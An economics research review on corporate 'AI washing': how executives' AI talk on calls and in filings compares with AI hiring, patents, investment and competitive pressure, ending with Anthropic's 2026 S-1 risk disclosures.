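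Executives' statements about spending can predict what their companies spend. Jha, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies*, used ChatGPT to score how strongly each call indicated higher or lower capital expenditure. The score predicted actual capital expenditure for up to nine quarters, even after they accounted for market value relative to assets and other usual predictors. None of the studies of AI talk applied this approach to AI budgets. A researcher could ask a model whether executives say they will spend more on AI, then compare the answers with operating expenses as well as capital expenditure. This would work best for companies where AI is a large part of the budget. The home-goods chain's $40 million, for example, is about 1% of its revenue, so an ordinary change in wages or rent could hide it.

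## Comparing AI talk with hiring

AI spending is hard to find in a company's accounts, but its AI workforce is easier to trace. Researchers estimate how much companies invest in AI from the skills and employers that engineers list on public profiles such as LinkedIn, and from the skills that companies ask for in job postings. Some have compared these estimates with what executives tell investors.

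### The AI-skilled staff share

The usual method comes from *Measuring Firms' Technology Use with Employees' Job Data* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2021), which infers a company's AI use from the jobs its employees hold. Patents identify companies that invent AI, but no comparable record covers companies that use it, and survey answers depend on how the question is worded. Babina and colleagues reasoned that a company that employs machine learning engineers is probably doing machine learning.

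The hard part is deciding which jobs count. A posting that asks for Python, a programming language, might be for an AI project or a payroll system. Babina and colleagues therefore scored each skill by how often it appears alongside AI. They chose four core skills (artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision) and searched 180 million US job postings:

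AI-relatedness of a skill = postings that require the skill and at least one core AI skill ÷ all postings that require the skill

TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks, scored 0.90, Python 0.12 and communication skills 0.003. Only 68 of about 14,000 skills scored above 0.7.

A posting counts as an AI job if the average score of its required skills is above 0.1. One of their examples lists eight skills, from machine learning (1) and text mining (0.63) down to research (0.01) and communication (0), and its average is 0.29. Another, for a "developer programs engineer", never mentions AI but asks for TensorFlow, and it qualifies with 0.15. For résumés, the rule is that the job must include at least one skill that scores above 0.7. The company's score is then

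AI-skilled staff share = AI-related jobs at the company ÷ all its jobs in the data × 100

If 15 of an insurer's 3,000 employees with online profiles hold AI-related jobs, the share of AI workers is 0.5%. That would have been high in 2018, when AI workers still averaged well under 1% of staff.

The measure has several advantages over text written for investors. Employees write their profiles for recruiters and colleagues, so the company's legal and investor-relations staff aren't involved in writing them. Résumés show whom a company employs, including people who joined through an acquisition, while job postings show only whom it wants to hire. The data covered 64% of US employees in 2018. However, job seekers can also exaggerate their AI skills.

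Among about 1,050 companies, those whose share of AI-skilled staff rose more between 2010 and 2018 also grew faster in sales, employment and market value, although the smallest third gained little. The companies with larger increases registered more trademarks and product patents but showed no gain in sales per worker. To check that growing companies weren't simply hiring more of everyone, Babina and colleagues looked at which companies had recruited from universities strong in AI research before commercial interest in AI took off. Those companies later hired more AI staff, and the extra hiring predicted faster growth.

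In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024), Cao and colleagues report that each 1% increase in AI-skilled employees was associated with a 0.6% higher likelihood of AI disclosure. AI talk is therefore a reasonable guide to which companies have AI staff, but investors can't infer from this result whether a company that has just started talking about AI will go on to hire anyone.

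### Li's comparison of calls with résumés

*AI Washing* (2025), by Boyuan Li, a doctoral researcher at the University of Florida, takes up that question. It follows 721 US public companies from the first quarter of 2016 to the second quarter of 2024, for a total of 20,135 company-quarters. The study leaves out information and technology companies, because many of them sell AI, and companies with fewer than 100 employee profiles. It also leaves out companies that never discussed AI on an earnings call, which excluded most of the 2,094 companies that met the other conditions.

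Li used only the prepared remarks, which reflect what executives chose to say, and not the answers to analysts. A model trained separately on each year's calls identified the 100 terms whose use was most similar to that of "AI", so the list could pick up terms such as "generative AI" in 2023. ChatGPT then answered eight questions about each passage that contained one of these terms. A passage counted only if ChatGPT judged that the company was actively investing in AI, that the investment was current, and that it required employees with AI skills. Li dropped the passage if ChatGPT found that the company was outsourcing the work or collaborating on it with others. The score for each call is

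AI talk = sum over AI terms of (similarity to "AI" × number of occurrences) ÷ total words × 100

If an executive says "machine learning" five times and "neural network" twice in 4,000 words, and the terms have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, the score is (5 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6) ÷ 4,000 × 100 = 0.13. That is far above the average of 0.009. At least three-quarters of the scores were zero.

Li measured AI hiring by counting the positions whose résumé descriptions contained one of that year's AI terms and dividing by the number of all positions with descriptions in the previous quarter. The average was 0.39% and the median was 0.04%.

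Li's 2026 conference poster changes both definitions. Talk now means plans to develop AI in-house, and only roles that contribute to in-house AI development count as AI staff. The new definition of talk makes the test fairer, because a company that announces a plan to build AI should need people to carry it out, whereas one that describes a system its engineers have already built has probably done its hiring before the call. The main result is the same under the old and new definitions. The poster gives few figures for it, so the detailed estimates below come from the 2025 draft.

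### Whether hiring follows talk

Companies that talk more about AI employ more AI staff. Li estimated how a company's share of AI staff depended on how much it talked about AI in each of the previous eight quarters. The eight estimates add up to a share about 0.67 standard deviations higher for a company that talked one standard deviation more than others in its industry throughout those two years. Li attributes this largely to lasting differences between companies, since larger and better-funded ones both talk more and hire more.

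The link disappeared when Li followed each company over time. The eight estimates added up to 0.002, and none differed detectably from zero. Companies that began to talk more about their own AI did not raise their share of staff with AI skills over the next two years.

The estimates show no link between talk and hiring, and they are fairly precise. They rule out an effect larger than about 0.015 standard deviations for talk in any single quarter, which is about two AI jobs per 10,000. Errors in the talk score are a greater worry than noise, because misread passages would pull the estimates toward zero. Li does not compare ChatGPT's answers with a human reader's. The staff share also changes slowly, and fixed differences between companies account for most of its variation, so there is little change for talk to predict.

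The score did predict hiring in the early years, which suggests that it captures something real. Before 2019, the eight estimates for talk added up to 0.33 standard deviations even when Li followed each company over time, but after 2019 they added up to 0.05. Li interprets the drop as a growing gap between what companies say and what they do. It may also have happened because a company that wanted machine learning in 2017 usually had to hire people who could build it, while a few years later it could rent a capable model from a cloud provider.

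The poster also counts cases of AI washing, in which a company talked about in-house AI and then hired no AI staff for two years. There were 246 between the start of 2016 and mid-2022, or about 38 a year among the 721 companies. They were concentrated in manufacturing, and smaller companies were more likely to be involved.

Company size alone could produce part of that pattern. If AI jobs were spread at random at the average rate of about 0.4%, a company with 150 employees would have no AI staff about 55% of the time (0.996 to the power of 150), while a company with 5,000 employees would almost always have some. A small manufacturer can therefore appear to be AI washing simply because it has few employees.

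The word "washing" also implies an intent to mislead, which neither transcripts nor résumés can establish. A company in Li's count may have exaggerated, or it may have canceled a project for good reasons.

Ju (2025), in *Caught up in the AI rat race*, uses a different definition, which also covers AI hushing, or disclosing less AI activity than a company has. Ju sorts companies into ten ranked groups by how much past AI investment they disclose, sorts them again by how much they actually invest, and subtracts the investment rank from the disclosure rank. A company in the ninth group for disclosure and the fourth for investment scores +5, which indicates washing, and one with the ranks reversed scores −5, which indicates hushing. Ju finds that overstatement increases with rivals' research spending. The scores are useful for comparing companies, but they cannot be used to measure how common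 washing is. Both rankings have the same average, so the average score is zero even if every company exaggerates.

### AI staff and patents

Li also tested whether talk about AI or the share of AI staff better predicted AI patents. A staff share one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly 25% more AI patents filed in the next quarter, and those patents were more valuable and more often cited. More talk was associated with about 3% fewer patents. The link between staff and patents held up to eight quarters ahead.

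The result for talk can be reconciled with *What Corporate AI Text Measures*, which linked companies' claims about their own AI to later AI patents. Li put talk and staff into the same statistical model, so the estimate for talk measures only what talk adds once the staff share is known. If companies with AI engineers both describe their work and patent it, claims alone will predict patents but add nothing to a prediction based on the number of engineers.

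The patent result is good evidence that the staff share measures the capacity to invent AI. Most people who file AI patents have AI skills, so a strong link is expected. The result is much weaker evidence that the share detects companies that use AI. For example, a hospital chain that licenses software to read X-rays would normally have neither AI engineers nor AI patents.

### Share prices and executives' pay

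Li's poster reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk was associated with a gain of about 0.2% in the stock price over the three days around an earnings announcement. The gain faded and became a 1.9% loss within a year. The share of AI staff had no immediate effect on the price, but a one-standard-deviation increase in it was associated with a 9.3% gain over 12 months. Wen and Guo likewise found that AI talk in China was linked to a brief gain.

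Both versions of Li's study find the short-run gain, but their long-run figures differ much more. In the 2025 draft, the gain linked to the staff share was about 25% over 360 days, nearly three times the 9.3% in the later version. Talk was still linked to a gain of about 1.4% after 360 days, and to a loss of about 1.2% only for companies that had no AI staff in any of the four quarters after the call. The reversal may therefore depend on how Li defines talk, and 9.3% is not a reliable estimate of the return on hiring AI engineers. Investors may also have bid up companies with AI staff after ChatGPT's release because AI had become popular, regardless of what those employees had achieved.

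Professional investors seem less easily swayed by AI talk. Li identified 98 funds that say they invest in AI companies and found that more of them held companies with a higher share of AI staff. Talking about AI also attracted a few of these funds, but the effect disappeared for companies that had no AI staff the following year. Fund managers could not have known that in advance, so they must have relied on other signs that the talk was empty.

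A brief rise in share price can still matter to an executive whose company is about to sell new shares, because a higher price lets it raise the same money by selling fewer of them. Li found that companies sharply increased their AI talk on calls held within a week before such a sale, without increasing AI staff. Investors rewarded that talk about seven times as much as AI talk at other times.

Pay gives executives a personal reason to care about the share price. Li measured this incentive with delta, the dollar change in a chief executive's wealth when the share price moves by 1%. A chief executive who holds $50 million of the company's shares and no options has a delta of $500,000. Li compared companies in the top fifth for delta with those in the bottom fifth, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Starting two quarters after the release, AI talk rose by about 0.9 standard deviations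 more in the top group. The difference in AI staff was too small to distinguish from zero. In the four quarters before the release, the gap between talk and staff had moved similarly in both groups.

The timing fits Li's explanation that executives with more to gain talked up AI. But delta is measured in dollars and tends to be highest at large companies, so the comparison is partly between large and small companies. Li adjusted for size and for fixed differences between companies, but this would not help if large companies simply reacted to ChatGPT more strongly than small ones. In addition, most talk scores are zero, and 0.9 standard deviations is about five times the average score, so a limited number of companies with very high scores could account for much of the difference.

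### Generative AI in calls and job postings

*Organizational Technology Ladders*, by Gregor Schubert of the University of California, Los Angeles, gives a more favorable comparison of adoption reported on earnings calls with job postings. Schubert used a language model to analyze the call transcripts in three steps. The first kept passages about the company's own adoption of generative AI and dropped those about AI products for customers. In the second, the model judged whether the text showed that the company was investing in the technology or had seen results from it. In the third, it acted as a hostile auditor, checking that the quoted evidence appeared in the transcript and lowering any label that was too strong.

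Schubert then calculated, for each broad sector of the economy, the share of companies whose 2024 calls showed adoption and the share with at least one job posting that mentioned generative AI in the 12 months to September 2024. Variation in one share accounted for 45% of the variation in the other, a correlation of about 0.67.

This is compatible with Li's results, because Schubert compared sectors at one point in time and Li also found that talk and staff go together across companies. As with the scores that Yu and colleagues compared with survey data, agreement between sectors does not show that the two measures agree for individual companies. Company size may also contribute to the agreement. A company with 10,000 postings is more likely than one with 50 to mention generative AI in at least one of them, and large companies are also more likely to discuss AI with investors.

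Job postings can capture AI use in non-specialist jobs, which a count of AI specialists misses. Schubert counts a posting if it asks for generative AI skills or describes work that involves generative AI tools. An advertisement for a marketing manager who will use a chatbot to draft campaigns would therefore count, even if the company has no AI engineers. Postings still miss employees who use AI on their own initiative, and a company that stops recruiting has no postings to count. Postings also show only the hires a company wants, which it may never make.

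### Companies that buy AI instead of building it

Talk about AI without hiring may not be empty, mainly because a company can adopt AI without employing anyone who builds it. Yu and colleagues suggested that most large companies buy AI as a service, and Ramp's payment records show that many small ones do too. Babina treats data on in-house AI and data on outsourced AI as measures of different things.

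Li's filter deals with part of this objection by dropping passages in which the company outsources its AI or works with others. The four invented insurers below, none of which employed AI specialists before the call, show what the filter can and cannot do.

| Insurer | Statement on the call | What happens next | Counted as talk? | AI-skilled staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Our engineers will build a model to assess claims." | It hires 12 engineers. | Yes | Rises |
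| B | "We will license a vendor's AI to assess claims." | It pays the vendor. | No | Flat |
| C | "We will build AI expertise into our claims teams." | It pays the same vendor. | Probably | Flat |
| D | "We will build AI expertise into our claims teams." | Nothing. | Probably | Flat |

The filter removes insurer B, which would otherwise look like an AI washer. It cannot separate C from D, because they make the same statement and hire nobody. The 2025 draft drops a passage only if ChatGPT finds evidence of outsourcing, so the filter keeps companies that don't mention their vendors. Presto Automation at first used another company's speech recognition in its drive-through product without disclosing it, so it could have looked like insurer C.

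Removing the insurers like B also narrows what the study covers. Schubert found that about a third of the calls that discussed investments in generative AI mentioned outside vendors, while 20% mentioned customizing models and 16% mentioned building internal chatbots. Some calls mentioned more than one. If the proportion using vendors is similar among Li's companies, the filter removes a good deal of real adoption along with the ambiguous cases. Li's result is therefore about in-house AI at companies outside the technology sector up to mid-2024. It does not show that companies in general fail to follow through on what they say about AI.

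Some companies also train their existing staff in AI. Schubert found that 13% of the discussions of generative AI investment mentioned training programs. If an insurer trains 40 of its analysts to build AI tools, it has invested in AI without hiring anyone, and its measured share of AI staff will rise only if the analysts update their profiles.

Babina and colleagues tried to include purchased AI in the staff measure by searching employees' job descriptions for the names of outside AI products, such as the virtual assistant Amelia, and adding those jobs to the count. The links with growth in sales, employment and market value became slightly stronger. This suggests that between 2010 and 2018 the original measure had not missed a large group of companies that grew by buying AI instead of building it. But the data end four years before ChatGPT. Buying AI then often meant a project that somebody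 had to install and maintain, and that person might well mention it on a résumé, while an employee who uses a chatbot for an hour a day may not.

The mismatch persists in newer data. Larridin, working with Carnegie Mellon University, scores companies' latest 10-Ks partly on the resources they commit to building or buying AI. Its hiring measure, based on 30,861 postings from June and July 2026, counts only roles that build AI. A retailer that spends heavily on AI from suppliers could therefore score high on its 10-K and zero on hiring without exaggerating anything.

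The staff share is therefore most useful for testing specific claims. If a company says its own engineers are building a model but no AI engineers appear among its employees, the claim deserves suspicion. If it says only that it uses AI, the absence of AI engineers shows very little, and payments to AI suppliers would be a better check.

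## How fear of falling behind rivals affects AI talk and AI investment

A company may adopt AI because it saves money, or because managers fear that rivals will pull ahead. Many companies express that fear in their risk factors. According to CIO Dive, a trade news site, the retailer Costco wrote in a 10-K that some competitors "have greater financial resources and technology capabilities", including quicker adoption of AI, and that failing to respond could cost it market share. In its 2023 10-K, quoted by Ju, the project-management software company Smartsheet listed AI among the changes sweeping its industry and stressed the need to "keep pace with these rapid technological developments". The law firm Pomerantz (2026) describes similar warnings for the 2025 fiscal year from Visa and from the video-game company Take-Two, which said competitors might succeed with AI while it failed.

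### The spread of warnings

Large companies now rarely mention AI in their annual reports without citing risks. According to CIO Dive, the AI software company Metal analyzed the 10-Ks of the Fortune 500 and found that 85% mention AI, up from 29% in 2022. Among the companies that mentioned AI, the share that discussed it only as an opportunity fell from nearly one in three in 2022 to 4%, or about 17 companies, in 2025. The share that cited both risks and opportunities rose from 58% to 78%. If the remaining companies wrote only about risks, their share rose from about 10% to 18%.

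Fear of rivals accounts for only part of companies' AI warnings. Companies cited cybersecurity most often, then regulation, then competition. Counts of these warnings vary widely between studies. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), which covers more than 30,000 10-Ks, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Cao and colleagues found AI risks in the 10-Ks of 310 of 4,166 companies (7.4%) in 2023, and only 46 of those 310 warned about competition. Companies probably added many warnings between 2023 and 2024, but the studies' methods must also differ, because Cao and colleagues' figure for 2020 was 2.1%, compared with 4% in the other study.

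### Competitive AI risk and share prices

Warnings about rivals are unlikely to be empty if they help predict how risky a company's shares are. *Information in Disclosing Emerging Technologies* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes six types of AI risk: competitive, regulatory, operational, cybersecurity, ethical and third-party. It links competitive risk to threats from rivals with superior AI technology. The paper compares each company's warnings with two measures of share-price risk in the following year. One is how much the price moved for reasons specific to the company, and the other is how large a swing investors expected, based on the prices of options contracts.

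Companies that disclosed AI risks scored higher on both AI talk and AI investment. Of the six types of risk, warnings about regulation, competition and ethics had the strongest links to these scores. The asset manager Mirova's summary, *Information in Disclosing Emerging Technologies, Evidence from AI Disclosure*, suggests that investors use AI risk disclosures to assess companies.

The evidence on warnings about rivals is thinner than that advice implies. No more than 46 companies gave such a warning in any year from 2010 to 2023. These companies usually warn that their own AI may fail too, and the correlation between the two warnings is 0.68. Cao and colleagues tested each type of risk separately, so the link with competition may partly reflect operational problems. The test also compares different companies in the same sector and year. It controls for size, age and debt, but a company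 that invests heavily in new technology may be both more volatile and quicker to mention AI. A more convincing test would follow a single company's option prices in the days before and after it first adds the warning.

### Measuring pressure separately from use

To find out whether competitive pressure leads to AI adoption, researchers need separate measures of the two. A count of warnings about rivals measures neither. Visa's 10-K describes risks from its own use of AI and also the risk of falling behind, but another company might warn about falling behind without using any AI.

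Copied text makes the count even less informative. Suppose a law firm that helps 40 regional banks with their 10-Ks adds a sentence to its template: "Our competitors may adopt AI more quickly than we do." The next year, 40 more banks appear to fear their rivals, although one lawyer decided to add the sentence. It will probably stay for years, since leaving out a risk can invite a lawsuit.

A researcher could count only warnings that are new or reworded, or discard wording that many companies share. Ju, for example, treats any four-word phrase that appears in at least 75% of a year's 10-Ks as boilerplate. But such a filter can discard warnings that reflect real fear, because a worried executive has no reason to reject the lawyer's standard sentence. Measuring pressure from rivals' actions is safer, because a company's lawyers cannot influence them.

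### Technological peer pressure

This is the approach Ju takes, in a study of 3,862 US companies from 2011 to 2023 that leaves out banks and utilities. Technological peer pressure compares rivals' accumulated research spending with a company's own:

technological peer pressure = ln(1 + rivals' weighted R&D stock ÷ own R&D stock)

A company's R&D stock is the sum of its research spending over five years, with older spending losing 15% of its value each year. A rival's stock counts for more if the rival sells in the same industries as the company, in similar proportions. Taking the natural logarithm (ln) keeps a few very large ratios from dominating the results.

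Suppose a software company has an R&D stock of $50 million. One rival with a stock of $2 billion has a weight of 0.9, and another with $1 billion overlaps only slightly and has a weight of 0.2. The weighted total is $1.8 billion + $0.2 billion = $2 billion, which is 40 times the company's own stock, so its pressure is ln(1 + 40), or about 3.7. That is low for the study, where the median company's weighted total was about 167 times its own stock.

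Ju then asks whether companies under more pressure talk more about AI than their staffing justifies. Ju ranks each company among its rivals from 1 to 10, once for how much it talks about AI and once for the share of its staff with AI skills, and measures the gap between the two ranks. A higher rank for talk than for staff (a positive gap) suggests AI washing, and the reverse (a negative gap) suggests AI hushing.

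Companies under more pressure had larger gaps the next year. A one-standard-deviation increase in pressure was associated with a 0.784 increase in the gap, or 14.9% of the gap's own standard deviation. This effect is modest for such a large change in pressure. Because the pressure measure is a logarithm, an increase of one standard deviation (3.0) means that rivals' research grows about twentyfold relative to the company's own. If rivals only doubled their research, the gap would widen by about 0.18 of a rank.

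According to Ju, one standard deviation more pressure went with increases in both parts of the gap: 1.34 standard deviations more talk and 0.48 more AI staff. The figure for talk is hard to believe, because it implies an increase almost three times the average talk score, while the gap moved by only 0.15 standard deviations. The direction of the changes is better supported than their size. The gap also widened with pressure when Ju measured talk from prepared remarks on earnings calls, and when Ju measured investment by AI patents instead of AI staff.

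Ju also checked whether the gap identifies companies that mislead investors. Among companies with a positive gap, 87% of the shareholder suits over AI washing were against the fifth with the largest gaps. Shares of companies in the top tenth by gap later returned about 3.3 percentage points a year less than shares of those in the bottom tenth. The returns fit the idea that investors had been too impressed by the talk. The suits are weaker evidence because lawyers look for bold public claims, so a company that talks a lot about AI will attract suits whether or not it has the staff to match.

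The link between competitive pressure and the gap between AI talk and AI investment was stronger at companies that relied on boilerplate to describe their investments. That fits the explanation that managers exaggerate where nobody can check. Ju also found a stronger link both at companies with the fewest AI staff and at those with the most, and suggests that laggards want to look more advanced while leaders want to deter newcomers. But this second result may be an artifact of the grouping. Companies within each group have similar staff ranks, so the gap depends mostly on talk. Since talk rises with pressure, the link would look stronger in both groups even if neither had a special reason to exaggerate.

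### AI hushing

In theory, there is good reason to expect the opposite result, because describing an AI project shows rivals what to copy, and this does more harm when those rivals have large research budgets. Earlier studies that Ju reviews found that companies facing more technological competition disclose less about their products and patent applications. Under pressure, a company might therefore invest more in AI and say less about it, or increase its AI talk by less than its investment. In either case, the gap between AI talk and AI investment would fall.

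Ju gives an example from 2021, when Microsoft announced that it would offer OpenAI's GPT-3 model through its cloud service. According to Ju, this pushed Google to speed up its work on text generation, which led to the chatbot Bard in 2023. But Bard came out after ChatGPT, and a popular rival product puts more pressure on a company than an announcement about cloud services, so the effect of Microsoft's announcement is hard to isolate.

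Ju's main result is an average, so washing at some companies can coexist with hushing at others. If pressure raised the gap by 2 ranks at half of all companies and lowered it by 0.4 at the other half, the average effect would be +0.8, close to the one Ju found. In a later version of the paper, Ju reports that the effect disappears where companies have strong reasons to protect secrets. A single company can also do both by telling investors that AI is transforming its business while keeping quiet about which tasks it has automated.

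Many companies in the study had more AI staff than their disclosures would suggest. In a quarter of the company-years, the gap was −6 or lower. This is weak evidence of deliberate secrecy, because more than half of the company-years contained no discussion of AI investment that Ju's method could detect. A company with many AI engineers would therefore get a strongly negative gap even if it had just never thought the subject worth discussing.

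### Does the study isolate fear of rivals' AI?

Ju's measure of pressure covers all kinds of research, so a drugmaker whose rivals run expensive clinical trials appears to be under pressure even if none of those rivals uses AI. Ju compares companies within the same industry and year, which removes the difference between drugmakers and software companies but not the differences among drugmakers. The measure also can't be calculated for a company that reports no research spending, because that would mean dividing by zero, so a retailer as worried as Costco about rivals' AI could still fall outside the study. The later version is more specific to AI because it also uses AI breakthroughs as a source of pressure.

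A company can also raise its own pressure score. If the software company in the example let its R&D stock halve to $25 million, its score would rise from 3.7 to 4.4 even if its rivals did nothing. A company short of money might cut research, hire fewer engineers and talk up AI to reassure investors. The shortage of money, rather than its rivals, would then widen the gap.

To separate pressure from such causes, Ju uses the tax credits that many US states give for research. Suppose that only the first of two similar software companies has its main rivals in states with credits. Those rivals do more research because it is cheaper, so the first company faces more pressure for reasons unrelated to its own managers. If the gap between its AI talk and its AI staff then grows wider than the second company's, pressure is the likely cause. Ju uses the credits to predict the pressure on each company,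 counting only rivals based outside its home state, and relates the gap to the predicted part alone. The resulting coefficient was 0.264, slightly larger than the 0.220 from a simple comparison of the same 17,044 company-years.

The credits are a weak basis for this conclusion. The method works only if they clearly affect pressure. Ju reports an F-statistic of 36.25, well above the usual minimum of about 9, but the t-statistic for the same relationship is only 1.81. With a single source of outside variation, the F-statistic should equal the square of the t-statistic, which is about 3.3. The higher figure may come from treating repeated observations of the same company as independent. If 3.3 is right, the credits barely predict pressure, and the corrected estimate will tend toward the simple comparison it was meant to improve on. The closeness of the two coefficients is therefore little evidence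 that the simple comparison is accurate.

The credits can also affect the gap in other ways. Rivals that expand their research may hire AI engineers away from the company, which lowers its staff rank even if it never exaggerates. A company based in Texas may have a laboratory in California and receive California's credit itself. Ju also describes the variable as the research stocks of rivals in states with credits, in which case it depends on how much the rivals chose to spend, for any reason, as well as on the tax rules.

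Ju's test of timing also has problems. In it, pressure predicts the next year's gap but the gap does not predict the next year's pressure, which suggests that pressure comes first. But the same model implies that any rise in pressure would grow by about a third every year without limit. This does not happen in real companies, so the model is a poor guide to cause and effect.

Even if competitive pressure widens the gap between companies' AI talk and their measured AI investment, exaggeration is only one possible explanation. A company that is behind its rivals may buy AI from a supplier because that is faster than hiring a team, and the purchase would not show up in its share of AI staff or its patents.

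The choice of companies also affects how far AI talk and AI staff seem to diverge. Ju removed 11,767 company-years with neither, because there was no AI activity to exaggerate or hide. Among the rest, Ju found almost no relationship between talk and staff, but this is partly because the two measures agreed in the cases Ju removed.

### Peer effects in adoption

An experiment avoids most of these problems because researchers decide which companies learn about their rivals. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026) describes one run within a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 companies. The researchers asked each company what share of similar companies used AI or robots. They then gave a randomly chosen half the figure for their own sector and size, drawn from the previous year's survey. All the companies then reported their own plans for 2027.

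Among the half of companies that received no information, 93% underestimated their competitors' AI adoption by at least 2.5 percentage points, and the average shortfall was 24.6 points. Companies that learned the true figure raised their forecast of competitors' adoption in 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%.

| Technology | Planned use by 2027, without information | Change after receiving information (percentage points) |
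|---|---|---|
| Robots | 37.6% | +6.7 |
| Predictive AI | 48.1% | +2.1 (not significant) |
| Generative AI | 52.2% | −0.2 (not significant) |

Cullen and colleagues estimate that each additional percentage point of expected adoption by competitors raised a company's own likelihood of planning to use robots by 0.7 points, a large effect. They found no clear effect on plans for AI, even among the companies that had most underestimated their rivals' adoption. But the AI estimates are imprecise, and increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI remain plausible.

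Cullen and colleagues suggest that AI plans had less room to rise because they were already so common. Robots are also an established technology that many companies use extensively, while most users of AI were still experimenting, so news about rivals' robots may seem more urgent. Another explanation is the study's design. The figure combined AI and robots, so no company learned how many of its rivals used AI, and a manufacturer may well have read it as news about robots.

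Even the result for robots does not prove that fear was the cause. A company that hears its rivals use robots may worry about losing customers, or it may conclude that robots must be worth the money. Cullen and colleagues call these the competition and learning motives. They reasoned that competition should matter less where a few companies dominate the market, but the effect there was, if anything, larger. The differences were too uncertain to be conclusive, though they suggest that learning plays some role. A German experiment by Menkhoff, which Cullen and colleagues cite, raised AI adoption, but Menkhoff told companies about both AI's productivity gains and its adoption in their industry, so the experiment cannot isolate the influence of rivals either.

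One experiment separates pressure from learning, but its subjects were parents. Bursztyn, in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, found that parents wanted AI more for their children when more other teenagers used it. Social forces raised the amount they would pay by more than 60%. Learning about other teenagers' use had little effect on what parents thought of AI's quality, which points to pressure. Information about possible harms made parents more likely to support a ban on AI in schools, but did not reduce their own demand. Companies could be in a similar position, each preferring a slower pace for everyone but unwilling to slow down alone. But parents do not have to show a return to shareholders, so the result is at best weak evidence about companies.

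The Italian results also complicate the idea that companies race because they see their rivals racing. Most of these companies, which had 96 employees on average, did not know how far their competitors had got. Large US companies probably know more, since their rivals file 10-Ks and hold earnings calls. But if rivals exaggerate in those filings and calls, a company could think it is further behind than it is, and invest or exaggerate in turn.

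### Rhetoric, investment or both

If fear of rivals produced only rhetoric, AI talk would rise with pressure and AI staff would not. Li's finding that companies did not hire more AI staff after talking more about AI is consistent with this, particularly after 2019. Ju's finding that AI staff also rose with pressure is not. Both findings could hold if some companies respond to rivals by hiring and others by talking, or if companies under constant pressure consistently do more of both. Li's test excludes such lasting differences between companies, while Ju's includes them.

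Some of the investment may have little to do with fear. When a technology improves, a company and its rivals may all invest because it has become useful to each of them, and their spending would then rise together as it would in a race. Companies asked about their motives do point to rivals, and Ju cites a 2018 article by the consultants Bughin and Seong that called competitive pressure the largest influence on AI adoption. But that article predates generative AI, and managers may find it easier to say that rivals forced them to invest than to explain the expected return.

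Cao and colleagues found that companies that discussed AI invested more in the following year than similar companies that did not, with capital expenditure higher by about 0.2% of assets and higher research spending. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for AI staff, so AI talk provided some information about investment that hiring did not. The researchers describe the companies that discussed AI as growing faster, but the model compares the size of next year's spending, not its growth, so lasting differences between companies could produce the same result.

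AI talk can also affect investment through the stock market. Cao, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) found in *Market Feedback about Emerging Technologies* that companies adjust their AI investment according to how the market reacts when they announce their plans. So a company that announces a project mainly to keep up with rivals could end up carrying it out if its share price rises, or a manager could drop a serious plan if the price falls.

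Ju suggests that managers may justify exaggeration by telling themselves that it will attract the money they need to catch up. The later version of Ju's paper finds that companies that overstate because of pressure do raise more capital. But the money does not seem to help them catch up, since they then operate less efficiently and produce slightly less AI innovation than companies that report their AI investment accurately.

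A laboratory experiment suggests why companies far behind their rivals might talk about AI rather than invest in it. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) had participants play companies that pay to move their technology up one step at a time. More competition led participants who were level with their rivals to spend more on research, and those who were behind to spend less, especially when they had little time to catch up. A real company that gives up on catching up can still write about AI in its 10-K, which costs far less than a research program.

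The evidence therefore suggests that fear of falling behind leads companies to invest in AI as well as talk about it. The evidence is much weaker for race dynamics, in which fear of losing to rivals makes each company move faster than it otherwise would. A company might invest because of a rival without speeding up the project, and none of these studies measures how fast it would have moved without the rival. Executives also have reasons to be cautious. Pablo Rios, who wrote Metal's analysis, told CIO Dive that finance chiefs feel compelled to invest in AI to stay competitive but must describe the results carefully, because a savings claim that fails could lead to a lawsuit. He found more than 20 Fortune 500 companies that gave "no assurance" their AI investments would pay off.

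The Italian experiment may eventually provide better evidence of how companies behave. Cullen and colleagues hope to survey the same companies again and link their answers to tax and customs records, which could show whether those that learned about their rivals went on to buy robots. Tax records would be less useful for AI, because a chatbot subscription is harder to recognize than a shipment of industrial robots. A version of the experiment that gave companies figures for AI alone, and then tracked their payments to AI suppliers, would test the fear that Costco and Smartsheet describe much more directly than counting warnings.

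## What frontier AI developers' filings say about competition and safety

Costco and Smartsheet fear rivals that make better use of AI, while the few companies that build frontier models fear rivals that build better ones. Some of these developers' own staff also think the technology could cause a catastrophe. Until 2026 investors had no securities filings from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two best-known independent developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confidentially submitted a draft S-1 for a public share offering to the SEC on June 1 of that year (Anthropic, 2026). It filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), on October 26. The SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, and the company priced its shares at $83 the same day (Anthropic, 2026).

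### Catastrophic risk and automated research

Risk factors make up about 30% of the 240,000 words in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to Chakravorti's *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026). Many cover familiar subjects such as competition and regulation. The Chinese site Huxiu counted nine risk factors on safety, six of them about AI itself (*Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股*, 2026). Those six include weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behavior and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors.

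In the most quoted passage of its filing, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Anthropic did not say there whether it shares those concerns. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI blogger Mowshowitz objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and the quoted sentence fits that description. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been blunter elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

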